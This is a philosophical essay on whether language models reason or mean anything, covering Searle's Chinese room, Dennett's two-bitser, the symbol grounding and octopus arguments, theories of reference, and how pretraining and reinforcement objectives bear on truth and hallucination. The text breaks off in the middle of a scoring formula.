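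Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Zenon Pylyshyn observed that, on Searle's view, she would probably go on talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, or reply that the chips might have the same causal powers as neurons. Both answers are coherent, but the first implies that someone could lose all understanding of her own language without anyone else noticing, and it is unclear whether she would notice.

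### A rule book that nobody wrote

Schank's team wrote their program by hand. If Searle were running a language model, his rule book would instead contain the network's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. A network that uses 100 billion weights per token needs roughly 200 billion of these operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, without stopping, this would take him more than 6,000 years.

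Searle had already considered neural networks. He replaces the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who each do the job of one unit in the network. None of them understands Chinese. He also points out that one man working step by step can compute anything that a parallel network can. So if computing isn't enough to make the man understand Chinese, it isn't enough for the network either.

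Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that the whole gym might understand Chinese even though nobody in it does, just as a brain understands English although no neuron does. Searle agrees that this could happen but says the computation wouldn't be the reason. Andy Clark thinks Searle was right about Schank's programs and wrong about networks, because networks have the flexible, fine-grained organisation that makes brains capable of thought. This may be a good reason to expect more from networks, but it doesn't refute premise 3, since multiplying weights is as formal as following Schank's rules.

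Replacing the rules with a network does make the thought experiment less convincing, though. Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker argue that we are reluctant to credit the room with understanding partly because it is so slow. Maudlin replies that being slow doesn't stop anything from thinking. He is probably right, but it is still hard to trust our intuitions about Searle's claim that the man would understand no Chinese, because a man who keeps 100 billion numbers in his head is very unlike anyone we have met.

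Training also changes where the meaning could have come from. Schank's programmers put the information about restaurants into their program, so it was natural to attribute the understanding to them. The developers of a language model choose its architecture, training text and training method, but they don't decide what each weight stands for. If the weights encode something about restaurants, researchers have to discover it. We therefore can't explain the model's apparent understanding by saying that a programmer put it there, though all its meaning might still come from the people who wrote the text and the people who read its answers.

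### Derived intentionality and the coin machine

Searle holds that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals" does not know that the symbol means four. Searle thinks we say that an automatic door knows when to open because we made the door for our own purposes. In his view, the door's intentionality is derived from ours, which is original.

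Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts what Searle says about simple machines but denies that people are different. His example is the "two-bitser," a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, which we can say means "there is a US quarter here now." If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts the device into Q, we say it has made a mistake. This counts as a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

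Someone now ships the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins on the same blanks as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the device to detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state now means "there is a quarter-balboa here now", and accepting a US quarter has become a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. If it had arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett says, its first response to a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing. Later responses would mean something once somebody started using it to detect quarter-balboas.

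Most philosophers would agree with all this, because the two-bitser is just a tool. Dennett then describes a far more sophisticated machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a giant robot that must keep you safe until 2401. Since nobody will be around to direct it, you design it to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and form alliances with other robots. It may even take up projects that go against your interests. But you built it for your own purposes, so anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the robot's is derived too.

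Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the robot. Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to preserve you, ours is derived too, because we exist to preserve our genes. Dennett accepts the uncomfortable consequences that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean and that sometimes there is no fact about what they mean. When the frog snaps at a metal pellet, its state might mean "fly", which would make the snap a mistake, or "small dark moving thing", which would not. If both interpretations fit what the state evolved to do, Dennett thinks no further fact settles which is right.

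Dennett considers the objection that natural selection doesn't interpret or intend anything, so our real intentionality couldn't come from genes that have intentionality only as a figure of speech. He answers that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. But that seems to be a reason to call our intentionality original, since nobody interpreted or used our ancestors' brain states. So Dennett's argument works better as an account of where intentionality could come from than as a proof that ours is derived.

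If an unthinking process can produce original intentionality, perhaps training can too. Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was arguing against, told him that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was first built but might acquire it by learning. Fodor objected that Dretske would need a sharp line between the time when a state is still acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. Language models do have something like it, since developers usually stop adjusting the weights before they release a model. But developers choose when to stop and could resume training later, and it would be strange if that choice determined whether the model's states could be mistaken.

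### Does meaning come from consciousness?

Searle's later work ties intentionality to consciousness. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He starts from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. Someone can want water without wanting H2O, even though water is H2O. Searle argues that no facts about her neurons or behaviour settle which of these she wants, so the difference must lie in how things seem to her, or would seem if the desire became conscious.

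Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that intentionality is inherent in conscious experience. Hearing "I saw her duck" is one experience if you take it to be about a bird and another if you take it to be about someone lowering her head. They think a brain with exactly your experiences would share much of what you think, even if it had always been in a vat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Horgan's later claim that this connection between experience and intentionality is the real moral of the Chinese room, where the man lacks the experience of understanding Chinese.

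If they are right, consciousness matters to the argument from intentionality because of its connection to meaning as well as to care. A model that isn't conscious would have no original intentionality. It might still be able to reason, because people often seem to reason unconsciously. Uriah Kriegel holds that unconscious states derive their content from conscious ones, roughly because their content is whatever an ideal interpreter would assign to them. If unconscious thoughts with derived content can be steps in reasoning, a sceptic has to explain why a model's states can't be. Searle could answer that our unconscious thoughts can become conscious, while a model's states can't.

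Consciousness also doesn't seem to be enough for meaning. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet without trees, where a picture of a tree falls from a passing spaceship. Someone there looks at it and forms a mental image exactly like one of ours. Putnam thought that this person's image would not be of a tree, because no one on the planet has ever encountered trees. Horgan and Tienson can agree that referring to real trees takes more than experience and still hold that experience supplies another kind of content.

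The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that is difficult for the view that understanding depends on conscious experience. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You have the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14, but the rest of your mind works normally and you answer "12". It is natural to say that you understood the question in some sense, even though your experience didn't match it. Similarly, if we learned that a language model has a brief experience whenever it processes the word "key", we would still need to know what makes that experience about keys.

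### Could a test show that a machine has original intentionality?

On Searle's view, no test of behaviour could show that a system has intentionality. He imagines a robot with a simulated human brain that behaves exactly like a person. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to the robot, but only until we learned that a formal program produces its behaviour. He thinks it is an empirical question which physical systems have the causal powers of brains, so in principle we could test for those powers instead. He compares this question to asking whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. But biologists can measure what photosynthesis produces, while Searle doesn't tell us how to detect intentionality except in ourselves and in creatures that resemble us. His view therefore gives us nothing to measure in a language model.

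Dennett thinks there is nothing for such a test to find beyond what a system does and what its states are for. We can investigate both in a machine, though the evidence will sometimes support two interpretations equally well. Fodor's position allows a more definite answer. If we knew which causal connections give a symbol its meaning, we could check whether a machine's symbols have those connections without having to ask whether the machine is conscious.

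If original intentionality comes from consciousness, we would need to test whether the machine is conscious and then find out what its experiences are about. A further problem for this view is that a being that talks exactly as we do but has no experiences would understand nothing, and nobody could tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection couldn't favor us over such beings, so it would be hard to explain why we evolved to understand language instead of merely behaving as if we did.

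Asking a language model whether it understands language doesn't help settle the question. In 2024 ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it understood English words. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it replied that the argument did apply and that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense. People have written a great deal on both sides of this question, so a model trained on their writing could give either answer whether or not it understood language.

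## Whether words learned from text alone refer to the world

Suppose a language model, asked who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, answers "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." Kurt Gödel proved it, so the sentence looks false, but it is false only if "Peano" refers to Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about him and so can't be a mistake about him. A defender of the argument from intentionality may well accept this. Grounded meaning is the first thing she thinks models lack, and a model trained only on text has never encountered Peano or anything else its words seem to be about.

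### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads her only to more characters, and however long she goes on, she never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

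While Searle asked whether the man in the room understands Chinese, Harnad asked only how a symbol could have a meaning that doesn't depend on someone interpreting it, and he thought this problem could be solved. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that a dictionary becomes useful once the reader knows enough of its words in some other way. On this account, those first words almost certainly get their meaning from our ability to use our senses and movements to pick out the things they refer to. People can then use Peano's name without having met him, as long as they have encountered some of the things that others mention when explaining who he was. This is a problem for a model trained only on text, because it doesn't seem to have any first words that are grounded in this way.

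A language model stores each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than as an arbitrary symbol. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that people use in similar ways, so the vector for "Peano" should be closer to those for other mathematicians' names than to the one for "spoon". This does little to solve Harnad's difficulty, because the model is still only going from numbers to other numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version of the difficulty the vector grounding problem.

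They also distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". A system could connect "Peano" to:

- the man himself (referential grounding);
- a stored image of his face (sensorimotor grounding);
- other words, such as "Italian" and "mathematician" (relational grounding);
- an entry in a database (epistemic grounding);
- whoever two speakers have agreed they are talking about (communicative grounding).

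Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. An image of Peano's face helps only if it is already an image of Peano, and endlessly many networks of words would be just as coherent as ours. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that Harnad's solution fails, which seems a little unfair, because the ability to pick out real things already involves a connection to those things and not just to images of them.

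### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point about language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it becomes very good at predicting what each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them.

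Bender and Koller think the islander writing to the octopus would eventually detect it. If the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus couldn't give a sensible answer, because it has never seen a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they change the story to allow that the islanders might never notice. Even then, the octopus's "coconut" seems to mean something only to the person reading it.

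The octopus argument depends on the premise that form alone (the signals and the patterns in them) carries no information about what speakers use it for. If the octopus could succeed, the argument can't depend on its mistakes. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what people intend to communicate with them, and they call it "hopeless" to recover those intentions from form alone.

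The premise is plausible if it means only that form doesn't determine what words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its members happened to write exactly the texts we write, a model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. So patterns in text alone don't determine that "Peano" refers to Peano.

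Patterns in text can still carry information about what people use words to talk about. People usually describe events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and what they write about cities partly depends on where the cities are. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from the internal states of language models. The predictions were better than chance and improved with model size. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, and it then produced good codes for other colour words.

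So the octopus could learn a lot about how things on the islands are related. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough for reference, because it is trivial to find some mapping between two sets of things. But the history of the words might determine what they refer to. A photograph of one identical twin may look exactly like a photograph of the other, but it is a photograph of whichever twin stood in front of the camera. Similarly, the model was trained on text by people writing about Peano, even if another community could have written the same text about something else.

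### Does meaning require intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think this history is enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.

They conclude that the outputs of language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone around her assumes that she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention helps to settle what she said. They think the point applies to all words, because any string of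 letters could have meant something else, and speakers have to latch on to one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for each kind of bat, and she intends to refer to the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak. Paul Grice's theory of meaning is more demanding, since it requires a speaker to intend that her audience respond partly because they recognise her intention. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie has no such complicated plan. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on Grice, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a thought about the cookie explains what the child says.

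They defend the second premise by describing how models work:

- A model receives text in tokens, which a program chooses by how often strings of letters occur and not by what they mean. "Jackson" may go in as "Ja", "ck" and "son".
- "Bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the cricket bat.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, so nothing tells it that its vectors stand for words.
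- Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.

The second of these points is true only of the vector a token starts with. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network adjusts the vector to fit the surrounding text, so "bat" ends up with one vector near "wings" and another near "wicket". This doesn't show that either vector is about bats, but it means the model can treat the two uses differently. The point about proteins applies to a type of network before training, and a network trained on English may differ in the relevant way from one trained on proteins. The point about prediction comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it treats the training objective as a full account of what the model has learned.

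Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of patterns of brain activity, unless their causes or history rule out most interpretations. If causes and history can do this for brains, we need a reason to think they can't do it for models.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's sentence about Peano is neither true nor false. We call it false because we pretend that a competent English speaker wrote it, as we might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning", and they think it explains how people can learn from meaningless text. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model's answer mentions a bat, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This explains how she chooses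 an interpretation, but not why the sentences she interprets this way are so often true, which they wouldn't be if she were reading ants' trails. To explain why they are often true, we have to mention that the model learned from people who were writing about the world.

### Borrowing a name

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. When people name a baby, others learn the name from them and pass it on, and later uses refer to the baby through this chain. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply the idea to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. She has said something about Peano even though her only belief about him is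 false.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the same could be true of a model. They reject the octopus argument's premise that a model's training text is mere form because, they say, the text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If the model belongs to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, its sentence is about him and false for the same reason as Lucy's. The octopus's "coconut" might also refer to coconuts.

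The main objection comes from Kripke himself, who says that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he hasn't borrowed the name's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be very slight, since many people couldn't describe it if asked. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even this intention, but they see none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak like everyone else isn't enough. If Lucy named her own aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept, and whether she was talking about the mathematician or the aardvark would depend on which concept led her to speak.

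Millière and Buckner describe two attempts to do without the intention. Koch (2025) argues that the intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a model's design already does this because developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement altogether. She points to children's use of names and to cases where people refer involuntarily, and she thinks mechanical repetition can be enough for reference.

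Koch's answer seems right about the aardvark. The example shows that something must distinguish continuing to use an old name from introducing a new one, but it doesn't show that only an intention could do this. Anyone who drops the requirement of an intention entirely still has to draw the distinction some other way.

Names that many people share are a further problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a name in an AI system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the main source for "Muhammad" might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. A model that told a different Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to Ali, which is absurd. But the conversation is also part of the history of the model's answer, so if a customer has just typed his own name, it is natural to trace the name in the reply to him. Hattiangadi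 and Schoubye seem to allow for this in their discussion of the word "tall", where they set aside cases in which the model relies on the user's prompt.

Jumbly Grindrod (2024) distinguishes linguistic intentionality, the way words in a public language are about things, from the intentionality of thoughts. According to Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Grindrod holds that facts about linguistic practice can fix what words mean even if the facts that would fix the content of thoughts don't. Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's idea that a word has a function that benefits both speakers and hearers and explains why people keep using it. For example, people have kept using "Peano" because it lets them tell one another things about Peano. If a language model's output belongs to this practice, it can be about Peano even if the model has no thoughts about him.

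### Models as libraries

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare language models to libraries and photocopiers, which pass on human writing, a view they call bibliotechnism. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning. In the same way, the name "Peano" in a model's output would get its meaning from texts people wrote about him.

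Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy but point out that a copier hardly alters the text, while a model can write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a model's outputs depend on whether text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye return to the community that writes the same texts as we do but means different things by them. A model trained there would write the same things, so they conclude that it responds only to patterns that usually go with intelligible text. This standard seems too strict. A fuel gauge responds to the height of a float and would give the same reading if something else held the float up, but it still makes sense to say that the gauge responds to the amount of fuel in the tank.

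Names that a model makes up are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald themselves discuss models that draw pictures with keyboard characters and name the parts. Suppose a model draws an owl and calls its left wing "Peano". The name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for that wing before. But if the user asks for a longer Peano and the model lengthens the left wing, it is hard to deny that "Peano" refers to the wing.

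Lederman and Mahowald respond that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain what it does. On this view a model could intend to name the wing. Pepp suggests instead that the model might have a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. Both answers abandon much of the original comparison with libraries, which don't intend anything or have anything in mind. To keep the comparison, one could say that the name refers to the wing because the user accepts it. This explanation works less well if the model introduces a label in its chain of thought and uses it for many steps before anyone reads it.

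Even if the library view is right about "Peano", it gives the name only derived intentionality, which most sceptics already grant.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can have more than derived intentionality. They draw on theories of how brain states come to be about things. On their account, a state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because a representation can be wrong, and smoke without fire isn't a mistake. A state gets this function from a history of selection or learning. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

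They think models meet the first condition through human testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have learned of it from others. The training text connects a model to uranium, and to Peano, in a similarly indirect way.

The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining selects a network for predicting the next token. If a web page says that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, "Peano" is the correct prediction, whoever proved it. So pretraining alone doesn't seem to give the network the function of getting facts about Peano right.

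Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training on human preferences can do this. Raters usually judge answers partly on truthfulness, so those who know that Gödel proved the theorem will prefer the answer that names him. The trained model's function then includes producing true statements, and it fails at that function when it generates the false sentence about Peano. It needn't succeed often. Prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful to them than a missed predator, but their states still represent predators.

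They suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt can set a standard of this kind for the length of a conversation, and that a model trained only on game moves, such as Othello-GPT, may acquire the function of getting the moves right.

Preference training may give the model the function of satisfying raters rather than this function. If the raters believed that Peano proved the theorem, they would reward the model for saying so. The same difficulty arose with Dennett's frog, since nothing seemed to settle whether snapping at a metal pellet was a mistake. One could reply that the developers asked for truthful answers, so a rater's mistake is a fault in the training and doesn't change the training's purpose. But this reply relies on the developers' intentions, and a sceptic who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality will say that the model's function is derived too.

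Training on answers that a program can check avoids the errors of human raters. However, these programs mostly check mathematics and code, and getting a sum right has little to do with whether a model's use of the name "Peano" refers to Peano.

A second worry is that the raters must already understand "Peano" as a name for Peano to mark the sentence false, so the training relies on the meaning it is supposed to explain. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's meanings depend on people in this way, but they say the same is true of most people's thoughts about uranium. I think the comparison is fair for what people learn through testimony, but people also have thoughts about water and chairs that they didn't get from anyone's words.

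If the function theory is right, we can look for misrepresentation inside a model. Millière and Buckner give an example in which a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher finds the internal state that normally records whether the subject is singular or plural, and sees that it is set to "plural". She changes only that state, to "singular", and the model then writes the correct verb. This is evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The same method could show whether a false sentence about Peano came from a state that records the wrong author. But we couldn't conclude that the state is about authors unless we already had a theory of what gives a state its content, such as the function theory.

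### Cameras, tools and robots

Many models now process images as well as text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that developers increasingly build them into systems that use tools. If Harnad is right, a camera and a body could supply the directly grounded first words that a text-only model lacks. For those who think a model inherits reference from its training text, "Peano" refers without a camera or a body, but a search tool would extend the chains of reference to people and things first named after training ended. On the view that a model is like a library, tools similarly give it newer texts.

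Giving a language model a camera shouldn't be enough to satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They say that networks trained on images also work only with vectors, so a picture of Peano would raise the same question about what the vectors mean. They would still need a reason to think that the system had a concept of Peano and that this concept led it to produce his name.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict those recordings. The network would have rich sensory information, but like a language model, it would learn from records of others' contact with the world.

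Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to real systems. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in its training that would give it the function of getting facts about the world right. In SayCan, a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot brings the apple, so the robot's body does not ground the model's words. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room to learn the names of unfamiliar objects. It looked at an object, received the text "This is a dax", and got a reward if it followed instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that "dax" refers to something for this agent, because its training depended on whether it picked up the right object.

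### Referring to Peano and meaning Peano

A word can refer to something even if whatever produced it doesn't mean anything by it. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, although the book can't think about him. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg (2025) similarly thinks that language models' words get their content through deference to the linguistic community, although the models lack the original intentionality that agency and conscious understanding require.

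Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that models understand anything or know what their words mean. They suggest that a model's states may be like the neurons that detect edges, which represent edges without understanding what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference matters to the question about reasoning because a system can hardly get from premises about Peano to a conclusion about him through a series of internal states unless some of those states are about him.

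But for the question of whether models reason, it matters whether the words or the internal states refer. The accounts of borrowed names and of libraries mainly concern the words a model produces. They could be right that "Peano" refers even if the states that led the model to produce the name were about nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is more useful to someone who thinks that models reason, because it covers internal states too, but it depends on the more doubtful claim about what preference training selects for.

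The argument that models lack communicative intentions has a similar gap. Leighton warns that even if models lack such intentions, it doesn't follow that nothing they produce is about anything. People can reason without trying to communicate. So to show that a model isn't reasoning about Peano, a sceptic has to argue that its internal states aren't about him, not just that it doesn't intend to tell us anything.

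## Whether language models aim at truth

A thought can be about someone without aiming at the truth about him. A novelist who has the mathematician Giuseppe Peano solve a murder in Turin is writing about the real Peano, even though she knows he never solved one. So even if a language model's internal states refer to the world, a defender of the argument from intentionality can say that the model isn't trying to represent the world accurately, and that reasoning requires that aim.

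### The aim of belief

The idea that beliefs aim at truth comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1970). He meant partly that we assess beliefs as true or false, and partly that anyone who believes something takes it to be true. He used this to explain why we can't believe things at will. If you offer someone money to believe that it is raining, she can pretend to, but she can't decide to believe it. If she knew she could believe it whatever the weather, she couldn't regard the result as a belief about the weather.

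David Velleman, in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), asks how believing something differs from supposing or imagining it, since all three involve treating it as true in some way. He answers that someone who believes that it rained accepts this with the aim of accepting a truth. If she finds the streets dry, she should give up the belief, but she could still suppose, for the sake of argument, that it rained. Velleman allows that this aim needn't be conscious, since her cognitive system can regulate her beliefs for truth without her intending anything.

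Philosophers distinguish theoretical reasoning, about what is the case, from practical reasoning, about what to do. If theoretical reasoning ends in belief and belief aims at truth, a process without that aim can't be theoretical reasoning. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that theoretical reasoning ends in belief. A law student who argues whichever side her tutor gives her may not be trying to find the truth, yet she can still make good inferences. An aim at truth is therefore more plausible as a condition on forming a belief by reasoning than as a condition on every inference.

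Whether models meet the condition depends on what "aiming at truth" means. It could mean any of these:

- **Reliability:** what the system produces is mostly true.
- **Function:** the system has the job of producing truths, so a falsehood is a malfunction.
- **Trying:** the system itself is trying to get things right, and treats evidence of a mistake as a reason to change its answer.

A thermometer that sticks has the function of showing the temperature, but it is unreliable and isn't trying to do anything. A weak student may try hard and usually be wrong. The argument from intentionality, as stated at the start, requires trying. But a sceptic who takes this requirement from Velleman can't insist on conscious effort, because on his account a well-regulated cognitive system is enough.

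### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The training text consists of N tokens, and q is the probability that the model assigns to each token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that come next. The formula has no term for whether the text is true.

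Suppose that 100 sentences in the training text begin "A bull charges the matador's cape because of its", and that 90 continue with "colour" and 10 with "movement". The 10 are right, since bulls can hardly tell red from green. The average loss on this word depends on how the model divides its probability:

| Probability of "colour" | Probability of "movement" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
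| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.08 |

Suppose people repeat a popular mistake 90% of the time and state the truth the other 10%. A language model trained to predict what they write has the lowest average loss, −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 (about 0.33 using natural logarithms), when it gives the mistake a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.1. A model that favours the truth has a much higher loss.

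A real model can use more context. If the sentence follows a paragraph about the eyesight of cattle, "movement" becomes more likely, and a model that can distinguish careful writers from careless ones will predict the words of both more accurately. Pretraining can therefore make a model reliable about many things, but only to the extent that information about what is true helps it predict what people write.

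Removing every mistake from the training text wouldn't solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining on error-free text should still produce a model that makes errors. They compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E), and ask a classifier to sort a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

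error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep it small. The term |V|/|E| is also small for something like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no pattern will reveal it, and the classifier can do little better than chance. Its error rate is then close to one half, so the model's error rate in generating such birthdays is close to 1.

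They also derive a rule of thumb from Alan Turing's idea that you can roughly estimate how much you have yet to see from the share of things you have seen only once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The rule applies to models that keep matching the distribution of text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting what people write.

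### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a different objective. For each problem x, training tries to increase

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The sum runs over every answer y the model could give. π(y | x) is the probability that it gives that answer, and r is 1 if the checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. J is therefore the model's chance of passing the check, which training raises on average across many problems. Developers often also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

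The more often people wrote that 7 × 8 is 54, the more next-token training would raise the probability of that answer, whereas the checker would never reward it. Training with a good checker should therefore make a model more reliable in domains that have one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably got 1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the prompt had told V3 to give only the number.

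This training also gives the best argument that a model has the function of being right. If selection can give a system a function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, then a model trained on sums has its present dispositions because they led to correct answers. A wrong answer is then a failure by the standard that shaped the model, whatever any human rater thinks of it. A sceptic can reply that the model's real function is to pass the check. The difference between being right and passing the check hardly matters in arithmetic, but a program can pass all its tests and still contain a serious mistake.

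It is harder to tell whether the training makes a model try to give true answers, because it favours any method that leads to correct answers, whether careful checking or a lucky shortcut. To find out which the model learned, we would have to study the model itself, for example by using probes to look for an internal representation of truth.

This applies only where a program can check the answer, as with sums, puzzles with known solutions, code that comes with tests, and proofs in a formal language. No program can check why a war began or whether a friend is angry. A model that learned to recheck its steps on checkable problems might also do so in history, and this might make it more reliable there. But no checker has selected it for getting history right, so it is harder to argue that being right is its function there.

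### Why models guess

William James pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, since a person could avoid every error by believing nothing, or believe every truth by believing everything. The reward in the formula above reflects only the goal of believing truths, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0.

Kalai and colleagues think this explains much of hallucination, in which a model confidently makes something up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, while his birthday is in the autumn. Guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading, because the expected score for answering equals the model's confidence in its best answer, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right,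 so it scores higher on average than "I don't know".

They propose taking points away for mistakes. Choose a threshold t, such as 0.9, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1−t) for an error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

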